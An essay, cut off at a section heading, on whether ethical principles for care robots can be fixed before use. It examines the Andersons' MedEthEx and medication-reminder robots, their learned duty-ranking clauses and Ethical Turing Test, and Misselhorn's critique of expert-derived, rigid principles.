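# Whether ethical principles for care robots can be fixed in advance, and the role of context in machine ethics

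## Care robots, machine ethics and what it means to fix a principle in advance

A care robot, or carebot, is a robot that takes over or helps with one or more of a human carer's tasks. Most of its users are old, ill or disabled, and it works in hospitals, nursing homes and private houses. Researchers have not agreed on a tighter definition. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor's definition, which covers any robot that helps to care for "vulnerable persons". *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) includes surgical robots and hospital delivery carts as well as machines that remind patients to take their tablets, and it sets no condition on what the machine looks like.

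Care robots have to act in situations where values conflict, and philosophers and engineers have argued since the mid-2000s about how they should do so. Some hold that designers can and should fix a robot's ethical principles before it starts work with the people it will look after. Others argue that nobody can do this well, or should try to.

### What care robots do

*Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen et al., 2026), a review of 248 publications, sorts the robots into two overlapping groups. Physically assistive robots fetch, carry and lift. Socially assistive robots talk, entertain, or help people keep in touch.

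Both sorts were at work in 2026. In Durham, New Hampshire, a wheeled Stretch 4 robot seeks out Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has a brain injury and dementia, several times a day. It asks whether he wants to exercise, plays a workout video if he says yes, and prompts him to take his medicine, eat lunch and drink water, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the robot as a research pilot. At a care home in Wuzhen, China, a service robot brings residents their meals, and the home also has a mobile shower system. The home's director told Chen (*Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern*, 2026) that bathing a bedridden resident used to take two carers and now takes one. Companion robots at Shenzhen Nursing Home recite poetry, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess, according to *How large is China's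 companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026). Both Chinese accounts appeared in state outlets, which have reason to show the technology at its best.

Lifting people is further from daily use. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) had AIREC, a humanoid robot, carry a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human intervention. The mannequin was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, and the robot's joints can bear at most about 35 kg, which rules out nearly every adult patient.

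Each of these jobs involves moral choices, though none looks like a moral dilemma. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, asks how often and how obtrusively a robot should intervene when the person in its care has stopped moving. Someone who worries about their health may welcome the interruption, while someone who values independence may find it maddening. If the man in New Hampshire answers no to the robot's question about lunch, someone must already have decided whether the robot asks again, how soon, and when it tells his wife. Repeating the reminder until he gives in protects his health but reduces his control over his day. Stopping at the first refusal preserves that control but puts his health at risk, and his dementia makes it harder to know how much the refusal should count. A similar problem arises when a delivery robot brings a tray to a closed door, since a resident who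 does not answer may be asleep, undressed or lying on the floor.

Leineweber and colleagues point out that the same monitoring function can let a person stay at home for longer in one setting and count as a serious breach of privacy in another. They conclude that sweeping judgements about social robots in elder care are often misplaced. They add that much of the literature still consists of hopes and fears with little evidence behind them.

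### Ethical designers and ethical machines

Two fields study these choices. Robot ethics covers how people should design and use robots, including whether a manufacturer consulted nursing-home residents before building a shower robot. Machine ethics covers how to make a machine itself behave ethically, including whether the robot should call a carer when a resident has told it to leave her alone. Poulsen, Burmeister and Tien (2018), in *A New Design Approach and Framework for Elderly Care Robots*, describe this as the difference between the ethics of design practice and the ethics of the product. Some writers use "robot ethics" for both.

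In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2007) distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent, a classification most of the field has adopted. An ethical impact agent merely has good or bad effects, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a range of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

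A care robot can be an implicit or an explicit ethical agent. A medication reminder that speaks at noon and calls the doctor after three refusals is an implicit agent. If it instead weighs the harm of a missed dose against the patient's right to refuse it, it is an explicit one. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Alejandro Rosas gives the general form of the implicit design as "if the facts are p, do x". The programmers use an ethical principle to derive this rule, but they do not include the principle in the program.

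AIREC shows that an implicit agent can also learn. Miller's team trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements and keeps those that score well. A simplified version of the method produced policies that threw the simulated patient or lifted it by the head or a single thigh. In the full version, the team chose which parts of the robot should touch which parts of the body, partly to make the transfer more comfortable, and the robot learned the rest of the movement. The robot itself has no principle about comfort that it could weigh against anything else.

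Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree, and a single machine can be both. Adam Poulsen's example in the 2019 collection is an autonomous wheelchair. To respect the user's independence, it lets an impatient user take over the steering, but it locks the controls and resumes automatic driving if the user is about to hit something. Alan Winfield wrote in the same collection that explicit agents existed only as a few laboratory prototypes. The typology is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses it against the European Union's AI Act. Whether anyone should build explicit agents for care is a separate dispute.

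### Where the machine's ethics come from

Designers also differ over the source of a robot's moral guidance. Misselhorn describes three approaches:

- A top-down design starts from principles and derives acts. The software holds that entering an occupied bathroom without consent is wrong, detects that the bathroom is occupied and that nobody has consented, and keeps the robot outside.
- A bottom-up design starts from cases. Developers train a neural network on many human verdicts about when a carer should have gone in, and the network extrapolates to new doors.
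- A hybrid design starts with a predefined framework of values and learns how to apply or weigh them. The robot arrives with privacy and health on its list and learns from one resident's corrections that she wants it to knock and then wait.

Part of the difference is easy to miss because the word "values" is ambiguous. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) observe that it can mean either what people in fact prefer or ethical principles that someone could reasonably defend. Watching how residents behave can show what they prefer, but it does not by itself establish which principles are defensible, since a resident may have given up closing her door only because staff always open it.

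Whether a principle is fixed in advance is a separate question from whether it is top-down or bottom-up. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, pioneers of machine ethics, built a medication reminder robot governed by a principle that a program had derived from ethicists' verdicts on sample cases. Misselhorn criticises the design as strongly top-down because the robot applies the finished principle rigidly. Poulsen and colleagues, in their 2018 review, class the Andersons' method as a hybrid because the principle came from cases. The two descriptions are compatible, since the first concerns how the robot uses the principle and the second how it was derived. The principle was still fixed in advance, because the learning ended before the robot reached a patient. For the same reason, a neural network that its developer freezes before delivery is as fixed, from the resident's side, as a written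 rule.

### Universal, absolute and fixed in advance

A value is something that matters, such as privacy. A principle, such as "respect people's privacy", states how the value should guide action. A rule, such as "knock before entering", specifies what to do in a type of situation. Critics of predetermined ethics for care robots tend to object to "universal", "absolute" and "predetermined" principles together, but these words name three separate properties. A principle is universal if it holds for every person and setting. It is absolute if it has no exceptions. It is predetermined, or fixed in advance, if somebody sets it before the robot is in use.

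Any of the three can occur without the others, as some invented cases show.

| Example | Universal | Absolute | Fixed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A duty to respect privacy, installed at the factory, which other duties can outweigh | Yes | No | Yes |
| A ban on striking people, installed at the factory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One ward's rule that the robot never enters bedrooms at night | No | Yes | Yes |
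| A duty not to deceive users, open to exceptions, which the maker adds after a year of complaints | Yes | No | No |
| One resident's order, in her second week with the robot, never to film her | No | Yes | No |

The duty in the top row is what the philosopher W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty, one that always counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed by another duty. Misselhorn gives the example of a promise. We have a duty to keep it, and that duty still counts when keeping the promise would cause harm, but our duty all things considered may then be to break it. Privacy likewise still counts when a robot opens the bathroom door on a man who has had a stroke, so the case refutes the claim that privacy is absolute but not the claim that it is universal. To refute the universal claim, a critic would have to find a person or a setting in which privacy gives no reason at all to stay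 out.

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the usual example cited against fixing principles in advance. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Moor notes in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that a robot that applied this law thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm, or might obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. These problems arise because the law always puts preventing harm above every other consideration. A duty to prevent harm that the owner's liberty could outweigh would avoid most of them, even if it were also installed at the factory.

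"In advance" is also ambiguous, because designers could set a principle before manufacture, before installation in a particular home, or before a particular act. The resident who forbids filming gives her order before any filming happens, but after the robot has been installed. The dispute over care robots is mostly about principles set before the robot and the person first interact. Engineers call the period after that run-time.

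### Four things a designer might fix

A designer who "fixes a value" might be fixing the list of values that the robot takes into account, what each value means, how the values rank when they conflict, or the act the robot performs. Privacy in bathing illustrates all four. The European project I-SUPPORT developed a robotic shower, with a motorised chair and a soft robotic arm, so that frail people could wash without help. In *A robotic shower system*, Klein and Schlömer (2017) discussed its ethics in focus groups with 14 older adults and nine professional carers.

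Although including privacy in a list of principles commits a designer to fairly little, leaving it out can matter a great deal. The Utilibot, a proposed home robot that Misselhorn examines, would track its user's pulse, blood pressure and other signs around the clock to protect the user's health. Its design doesn't address how to reconcile this monitoring with privacy, so nothing in it would make the robot stop watching when the user is in the bathroom.

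In an example from Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, a nurse protects a patient's privacy by drawing the curtain before a bed bath. How a shower robot should protect privacy depends on what the word means. If it means that no other person sees one's body, the robot does better than any nurse, and some of Klein and Schlömer's older participants preferred the machine for that reason. But a robot full of sensors may do worse than a nurse if privacy means control over what anybody records. Leineweber and colleagues found both considerations in the literature, which notes that robots have no personal interest in what they observe and that they collect and transmit health data. Two designers could therefore agree to fix privacy in advance as a principle and still build quite different robots.

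Carers in the focus groups said that washing someone also gives them a chance to check the skin and catch pressure sores early. A shower without an observer protects privacy but removes that check. Klein and Schlömer had eleven of the older adults and all nine carers stick dots on the values they thought most important for the system. The older adults gave autonomy nine dots, self-conception (how using the device affects one's picture of oneself) seven, privacy four and safety three. The carers gave autonomy and safety eight each, justice six, privacy four and self-conception none.

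Twenty people are too few to show how common such differences are, and the facilitators felt that participants' grasp of the definitions weakened as the sessions went on. The exercise also shows how easily a designer could misread a ranking. The older adults gave safety few dots, yet in discussion every group treated it as a condition the shower had to meet before anything else. A robot programmed to weigh principles by their dots alone would sacrifice safety for other principles, which the participants had never agreed to.

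Suppose a designer has chosen a care robot's principles, defined them and ranked health above privacy. A resident has sat still in the shower for two minutes. The robot could speak to her, turn off the water, ring for a carer or unlock the door. The ranking doesn't settle which it should do, because the right response depends on whether she has fainted or is enjoying the warmth. Poulsen and colleagues make the general point in their 2018 review that professional codes oblige carers to keep patients safe, but carers work out how to do so in practice.

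A designer can nonetheless fix the act directly, with a rule that the robot rings for help if the person in the shower has not moved for ninety seconds. This is Rosas's implicit agent again, because the robot follows the rule while the designer alone works out the list of principles, their meanings and their ranking. Fixing one of these four things therefore does not commit anyone to fixing the others inside the machine. Someone can consistently want the list fixed in advance and the ranking left to the person in the shower.

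### Impossible or unwise

The claim that designers cannot fix universal values for care robots before use needs testing. It must mean that no designer can get those values right for every person and setting before the robot is used, since anyone can write "respect privacy" into a program. Fabio Fossa, in the 2019 collection by Poulsen and colleagues, divides the task into identifying the values, translating them into computer language and building machines that function accordingly. He calls this task "far from trivial and perhaps impossible". The difficulty could lie in any of the three steps. Better engineering might help if the obstacle is translation, but not if people's values differ too much for one list.

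The other claim is that fixing universal values in advance is unwise, even for a designer who could get them right. This follows an example from Moor, who imagines a robot competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal. She would probably still want to decide for herself, and with good reason. A set of principles that fitted everyone would refute the claim that fixing values is impossible, but not the claim that it is unwise. If a badly designed robot harms its users, that shows it was unwise to fix those particular principles, but it is little evidence about whether better ones exist. Either claim might also be true of how values are ranked but false of which values are on the list.

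## The case for principles chosen before the robot is used

If a patient refuses a tablet, a reminder robot will do something, even if it only falls silent. The main argument for fixing its principles in advance is that people should settle openly, before anyone refuses anything, what it will do. The Andersons, a computer scientist and a philosopher, have worked on this argument since the turn of the century and have built several systems to support it. In outline it runs:

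1. Care robots already act in situations where some acts are morally better than others.
2. Patients, relatives and carers need to predict what a robot will do, find out why it did it, and challenge it.
3. Almost everyone accepts certain duties, and informed people agree about many of the cases in which those duties conflict.
4. Designers should therefore state the duties, and a way of resolving conflicts between them, before anyone uses the robot.

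### Why state principles beforehand

The argument applies even to robots that never make life-or-death decisions. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics* (2011), discuss a home-care system that watches the woman it looks after and promises to remind her when her favourite show is on. Watching her may violate her privacy, and keeping the promise may conflict with a more important duty. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson goes further, arguing that a machine dealing with people can always act in better or worse ways, so its principle should govern everything it does, "no matter how trivial".

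In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* (2010), the Andersons conclude that robots need principles they can apply to situations nobody anticipated. They argue that designers can't instead write an instruction for every situation, because nobody can foresee them all, and that a robot forbidden to do anything that raises a moral question would be of little use.

A stated principle makes a robot's behaviour easier to predict because an inspector can read it before the robot reaches a ward. It can also make the robot's acts easier to trace. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, derive each part of a robot's principle from particular cases, so someone who objects to an act can look up which part produced it and which case that part came from. In the 2019 collection by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons also say that the humans who designed and built a machine should ultimately be blamed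 for its unethical behaviour. It is easier to hold those people responsible if they chose the principle than if the robot learned it from its users.

The Andersons rely on agreement about cases, and there is much less agreement about theory. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, surveyed the field and found no consensus on which ethical theory suits which domain. In *METHAD*, which presents a later program that advises on dilemmas in hospitals, Meier, Hein and colleagues also describe choosing a moral theory as difficult. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, reply that philosophers discuss the dilemmas they haven't resolved, which makes it look as if they have resolved none, much as disasters crowd out good stories in the news.

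A critic's work gives some support for this. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a machine may have only one duty, to satisfice expected welfare, which means bringing about enough of it rather than as much as possible. Yet this theory yields the same verdict as the Andersons' theory in the Andersons' own example of a robot for elderly patients. So people with rival theories can agree on a case, but several principles can fit the same agreed cases and still give different verdicts on the next one.

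Even if all three premises are true, they don't quite establish the conclusion. An inspector could read a preference that a resident entered in her second week as easily as one installed at the factory, and the robot would be just as predictable from then on. The premises show only that principles should be explicit and settled before the robot acts on them. The best reason for settling any of them before the robot meets the resident is that it has to act on its first morning, when it has no information about her. Susan Anderson gives another reason in the 2021 interview, where she warns against copying human values wholesale into machines because humans so often behave badly. A robot that took all its principles from a household might copy a relative's impatience.

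### Ross's duties and the principles of medical ethics

The Andersons' first program, JEREMY, implemented Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism rather than a list of duties. On this theory, the right act is the one that produces the most net pleasure. The user estimated how pleasant an act would be for each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied the two figures for each person and added up the results. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) abandoned the theory in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* because it could permit killing one person to save several others.

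Anderson and colleagues turned instead to W. D. Ross, who argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that we have several prima facie duties, none of which always overrides the others. He listed seven, though he allowed that the list could change: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making amends), gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and self-improvement. Ross offered only intuition for resolving conflicts between duties. Anderson and colleagues regard this as a serious gap, because a person could do whatever he liked and then say that the duty supporting it was the weightiest.

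In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed a shorter list than Ross's for medical ethics. They kept beneficence, non-maleficence and justice and added respect for autonomy, which reflects a move away from doctors deciding for their patients. The four principles are prima facie, like Ross's duties, and the approach is now known as principlism.

In later editions Beauchamp and Childress base the principles on what they call the common morality, the norms shared by all people committed to morality, whatever their culture. These norms include not killing, keeping promises and telling the truth. A religion or a profession may add norms of its own, but these do not bind everybody. On their account, this makes the principles universal but not absolute. They also don't think the shared norms can settle by themselves what anyone should do, so they describe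 two methods for deciding that.

Specification narrows a principle by stating when, how and to whom it applies. "Respect autonomy" might become "do not give a competent patient a medicine she has refused". For a reminder robot, it might become "if a competent patient refuses a painkiller, do not ask again for two hours". Balancing means judging which principle weighs more in a particular case. Beauchamp and Childress set conditions on balancing so that it does not become a matter of intuition, as it is for Ross. Someone who overrides a principle needs good reasons and a realistic prospect of achieving the aim, must have no morally better alternative, and should infringe the principle as little as possible.

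If Beauchamp and Childress are right that people everywhere share a common morality that includes their four principles, a designer can put those principles into a robot bound for any country. But people who share all four can still specify and balance them differently, and they may agree on norms this general partly because the norms leave so much open. A designer who wants the robot to act alone must specify and balance the principles beforehand or give the robot a procedure for doing so, which is what the Andersons set out to build.

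### How MedEthEx learned a principle from four cases

MedEthEx was a program that advised health workers on one dilemma. When a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. All of the four principles except justice are relevant to this dilemma.

Anderson and colleagues gave each of the two acts a score on each duty. For non-maleficence, +2 means the act will probably prevent severe harm and −2 means it will probably allow severe, preventable harm. The beneficence scores measure quality of life in the same way. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A decision is fully autonomous if the person making it understands enough of the facts and is free from outside pressure and from inner constraints such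 as pain or irrational fear.

The team then took verdicts from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from its own ethicist, whose views it describes as reflecting a general consensus. It used four cases for training. Each cell below shows the score for trying again, then the score for accepting.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy | Verdict |
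| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +2 | Accept |
| A medicine that might ease some symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Try again |
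| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast | 0 / 0 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +1 | Try again |

The program works with the differences between the two acts. In the antibiotic case, accepting is 4 points worse than trying again on harm, 4 points worse on benefit and 3 points better on autonomy. These differences form a positive example of one act being preferable to another. Swapping the acts gives a negative example, so four cases yield eight examples.

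Inductive logic programming, the learning method, searches for a logical rule that is true of all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. As Anderson and Anderson describe it for their later system, the search begins with a rule so general that it declares any act preferable to any other. The program raises the minimum difference that the rule demands on each duty until the negative examples drop out. If a positive example drops out as well, the program adds another clause to cover it. MedEthEx ended with four clauses, and one act is preferable to another if any of them is true:

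- It is at least 3 points better on autonomy.
- It is at most 1 point worse on harm, 3 points worse on benefit and 1 point worse on autonomy.
- It is at least 1 point better on harm and at most 2 points worse on autonomy.
- It is at least 3 points better on benefit and at most 2 points worse on autonomy.

Accepting the religious man's refusal satisfies the clause about 3 points of autonomy, so the program advises the doctor to accept it, although the patient will probably die. If he refuses the same antibiotic because of a false rumour instead, accepting his refusal scores +1 on autonomy rather than +2. Trying again to change his mind is then 4 points better on harm and only 2 points worse on autonomy. This satisfies the clause about harm, so the program advises the doctor to try again. The drug, the infection and the danger are the same in both cases, and the advice changes because of a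 single point on the autonomy scale, which depends on a human's judgement of the patient's reasons.

The learned principle is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The dilemma has 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy). The program learned the principle from verdicts on four of them and applied it to the other fourteen. In the nine cases where the decision is fully autonomous, the advice is to accept the refusal. In the other nine, it is to challenge the refusal in seven and accept it in two. The set of cases is small, and an ethicist could have written the principle directly in one sentence. The achievement was to derive it from verdicts on cases, which ethicists find easier to agree on. Nallur notes that nobody ever tested MedEthEx in its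 intended setting with the people it was meant to advise.

A simpler program that gave each duty a fixed weight and added up the weighted scores could not reproduce the ethicists' verdicts in the training cases. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Accepting the religious refusal requires that 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*. Trying again with the cancer patient requires that 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, or *n* + *b* > *a*. Together these give 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible. The weight the ethicists give to autonomy relative to health varies with the case. They let a fully autonomous refusal outweigh even death, while a doubtful one gives way to a small harm. A principle fixed in advance can therefore still make the importance of a duty depend on the situation.

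### What the robot does when a patient refuses

The Andersons next moved from advising people to controlling a machine, putting a principle for medication reminders into Nao, a small humanoid robot. In Scientific American they write that, to their knowledge, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. Nao could find a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and e-mail an overseer, typically a doctor. The overseer entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest good the medicine could do, and how long before that good was lost. The robot used these figures to calculate how far each act satisfied or violated its duties over time.

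Anderson and Anderson give the scores for a patient whose health will suffer if he skips a dose. Notifying the overseer gets +1 for preventing harm and −1 for autonomy, and not notifying gets the reverse. Under the learned principle, notifying is preferable if it is at least 1 point better on harm or at least 3 points better on benefit. Here it is 2 points better on harm, so the robot e-mails the overseer. If the medicine would only make the patient slightly more comfortable, notifying is 2 points worse on autonomy and only 2 points better on benefit, so the robot does not notify the overseer.

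Unlike MedEthEx, this principle has no condition about whether the refusal is fully autonomous, because the Andersons assume a competent adult. If a patient refused an antibiotic on religious grounds, the robot would therefore e-mail a doctor, though MedEthEx would advise his doctor to accept the decision. The two results are compatible, since the doctor who receives the e-mail can still respect the refusal. But the robot reports every patient whose refusal might harm him, whatever his reasons.

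The Andersons imagine a fuller version, EthEl, working in an assisted living facility. A resident deep in conversation puts off a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and EthEl accepts the delay. Later a doctor indicates that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without it. EthEl reminds him again, and when he ignores the reminder, EthEl goes to find a nurse. The same principle produces both responses, which differ because the scores have changed.

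Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) ran a version of this design, with six possible acts and seven duties, in simulation and on a real robot. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) gives the scores for a robot with a full battery that has just reminded a patient to take a medicine, which the patient refused. The table lists the acts in the order the robot ranks them. It leaves out two duties, concerning lack of interaction and prolonged immobility, on which every act scores zero.

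| Act | Keep commitments | Stay ready for work | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Go and look for other tasks | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
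| Remind the patient again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The learned principle has ten clauses. Warning the patient ranks above notifying the overseer because it violates autonomy less and the two acts otherwise score the same. This matches Beauchamp and Childress's condition that one should infringe an overridden principle as little as possible. Warning also ranks above going away because it scores 2 points better on harm. If the patient ignores the warning, the robot can then notify the overseer.

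The same robot provides a test of the claim about inspection. Liao and colleagues concede that the existing version could not explain its choices, because the links between what it perceived, the scores and the clauses were only implicit. Their remedy is a formal method that shows, for each rejected act, the clause under which another act ranked higher. A nurse could use it to find out why the robot warned a patient before notifying her. But to learn why notifying scores −2 for autonomy and warning only −1, she would have to consult the examples from which the designers derived the scores.

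### What is fixed and what is learned

Those examples came from the project's ethicist. The robot turns its sensor readings and initial input into ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "refused medication" and "ignored warning". A decision tree then converts these into scores. The designers built the tree from situations the ethicist had scored by hand. The learned principle only compares the scores the tree produces.

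| Part of the eldercare robot | Where it comes from | When it is settled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The list of duties | The project ethicist, working with GenEth | Design |
| The scores for each act in each situation | A decision tree built from the ethicist's examples | Design |
| The principle that ranks the acts | Inductive logic programming on agreed cases | Design |
| The facts of the present situation | Sensors and initial input | Use |
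| The act the robot performs | The ranking of acts by the principle | Use |

GenEth, the program named in the table, develops a principle for a given domain through dialogue with an ethicist. It starts with no duties. The ethicist enters a case, names the morally relevant features and says which act is right. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program flags the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. The list of duties can therefore grow, but only during this dialogue.

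The Andersons therefore settle three of the four things a designer might fix, namely the list of values, their meaning (in the form of scores) and their ranking, at the design stage. They leave the fourth, the act, open. Only the medicine, the time and what the patient does vary from one patient to the next.

### The test against ethicists' judgements

To check the principles, Anderson and Anderson devised an Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's. There was no question on which a majority of the ethicists disagreed with the system.

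The result is weaker than it looks. About 60% of the questions were cases the system had learned from. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, agreement is 95 answers out of 112, or 85%. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with no more than two on any question, so two ethicists must have disagreed with the system on six questions. The four independent ethicists therefore split evenly on six of the 28 questions, and the project's own ethicist made the majority.

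The Andersons suggest that rewording the questions to make the moral features clearer would raise agreement. It might, but whoever writes the questions would then be doing part of the ethicist's work by pointing out which features matter. The test also compares the system only with ethicists, so it cannot show whether patients would accept the system's answers. Nallur describes objective validation as an unsolved problem for the whole field, which mostly checks its machines against set dilemmas.

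### Whose agreement, and about which values

Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, calls the Andersons' work the most detailed and promising attempt to give an elder-care system moral capacities, but she rejects it because it relies on ethical experts, recognises too few values and is too rigid towards the individual.

Misselhorn objects to relying on experts because it's unclear who counts as one. Reasonable people hold incompatible views of a good life, and in a liberal democracy they have a right to. Ross himself started from the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people", who need not be professional ethicists. Misselhorn also appeals to normative individualism, the view that a moral decision must be justifiable to the people it affects, given their own concerns and interests. In elder care these are the people who need care, their relatives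 and their carers, and the most direct way to learn what they value is to ask them. She accepts that their answers can mislead. Some old people have come to believe that they deserve little, or that they are useless and have no right to go on living. Philosophers call wishes shaped by such hardship adaptive preferences. She proposes discussing the answers with them in interviews and focus groups, rather than letting experts decide for them.

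Susan Anderson maintains in the 2021 interview that applied ethicists who know a domain "have an expertise that others lack". The Andersons' main defence, though, is that they use only cases on which ethicists agree, which keeps disputed doctrines out of the machine. This answers part of the objection, since if Kantians and utilitarians both say that a robot should fetch a nurse for someone in distress, their disagreement about why hardly matters. But agreement among ethicists does not show that the people affected would say the same. In the focus groups on the robotic shower, older adults cared about how the device affected their self-image, which the professional carers overlooked. A consensus among professionals could leave out a value that only users would think of, without the professionals noticing.

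Misselhorn agrees that autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence matter in care, but says they are too few and too coarse. They don't separate physical health from mental well-being, and they leave out dignity, self-respect, bodily integrity and the privacy of the data the robot collects.

In principle, GenEth can address the shortage of values, because an ethicist can add a duty whenever two cases call for it. The Andersons' list grew from three duties to seven, with the addition of keeping commitments, staying ready for work, preventing a lack of interaction, and preventing prolonged immobility. But none of the values Misselhorn found missing was added, not even privacy, which the Andersons had raised when discussing the home-care system. The method adds a value only if someone enters a case that depends on it. Other researchers have since searched for values more systematically. Abbo,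 Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed the literature on robots in healthcare, education and private homes and had two focus groups of technology ethicists validate the resulting list. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) draws on several groups of stakeholders, which is closer to what Misselhorn asks for. Designers can therefore correct the shortage of values without giving up principles chosen in advance.

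### The individual patient

Rigidity is harder to correct. Misselhorn argues that the Andersons' program learns the same rule for everyone, whether a patient worries about her health or values her independence.

The eldercare robot supports her argument. None of its ten perceptions records who the patient is or why she refused. Adjusting the scores for a particular patient wouldn't help much either, because the clause that ranks a warning above going away requires an advantage on harm but sets no limit on the loss of autonomy. Even if an engineer gave warnings the worst possible autonomy score for an especially independent woman, the robot would still warn her or notify the overseer before leaving her alone.

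Misselhorn concludes that the Andersons' method itself prevents any adaptation to the individual, because ethicists make the judgements. That seems too strong. In MedEthEx, a man's religious beliefs decided the case because ethicists judged that they should. Ethicists could equally agree that two patients with the same prescription but different values should be treated differently, and a program could learn from such a pair of cases. The designers would have to add a feature for the patient's own values and give the robot a way to discover them. The result would be close to Misselhorn's own design, in which each user ranks the values. Her objection succeeds against the robots that the Andersons built but not against advance principles in general, because "give more weight to what this patient cares about" is itself a principle that a designer could install before the robot is used.

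Later work shows that a predictable robot can also be adjustable. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a reminder robot that acts from adjustable character traits and learns from the example of people with good moral judgement. If a resident tells it to "snooze", it waits three simulation steps before following up. After three follow-ups, it also considers recording and reporting the missed dose. Two ethicists commented on its behaviour, but their comments, like the Andersons' test, don't show what residents would think of it.

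### Keeping machines out of disputed domains

The Andersons answer all such worries more generally by arguing that machines should not make decisions on their own in domains where ethicists disagree. In the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, they recommend keeping humans in the loop in these domains. This is a real concession to their critics, and it is workable in a nursing home with staff on duty, where the robot can handle the agreed cases and fetch a nurse for the rest.

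However, the rule is only as clear as its definition of agreement. Anderson and Anderson treat a majority of five ethicists as a consensus. If they required unanimity, 11 of their 28 questions would lack a consensus. The boundaries of a domain are also uncertain. The most contested topic in their test was whether to try again when a patient refuses treatment. They comment that nobody is likely to expect a machine to work in such a sensitive area, but a robot that reminds people to take medicine enters that area when someone refuses a second time.

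When a patient lives alone, there is no nurse nearby, so the robot can't leave a disputed decision to somebody else in time. If it does nothing, it accepts the patient's refusal, but if it contacts a doctor or her daughter, it overrides her wish to keep the matter private. Someone has to choose a default for the robot, whether or not ethicists agree on one. The rule could still forbid selling the robot to people who live alone, but they are among those who could benefit most from it.

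Susan Anderson and her husband used to hold that machines should not operate autonomously where lives are at stake, because such decisions are controversial. In the 2021 interview she makes an exception for driverless cars. She argues that they would kill fewer people than human drivers do, so it is worth letting the majority in each society decide how they should behave in a crash, if that persuades people to accept them. The same reasoning could justify using a care robot where people disagree about what it should do, if the patient would otherwise have no help at all. It would also give the people affected some of the say that Misselhorn wants for them. But the public needs a common rule for crashes because they involve everyone on the road, whereas a patient's refusal to take a tablet mostly concerns the patient, who may disagree with the majority about what the robot should do next.

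## How the setting, the person and the culture change what a care robot should do

A reminder robot might ask one patient again but leave another in peace. People who reject predetermined ethics for care robots often use such differences to argue that the right act depends on the context, so nobody can settle it before the robot arrives. Whether that conclusion follows depends on whether the context changes the principle the robot should follow or only what the same principle requires.

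### Facts, weights and meanings

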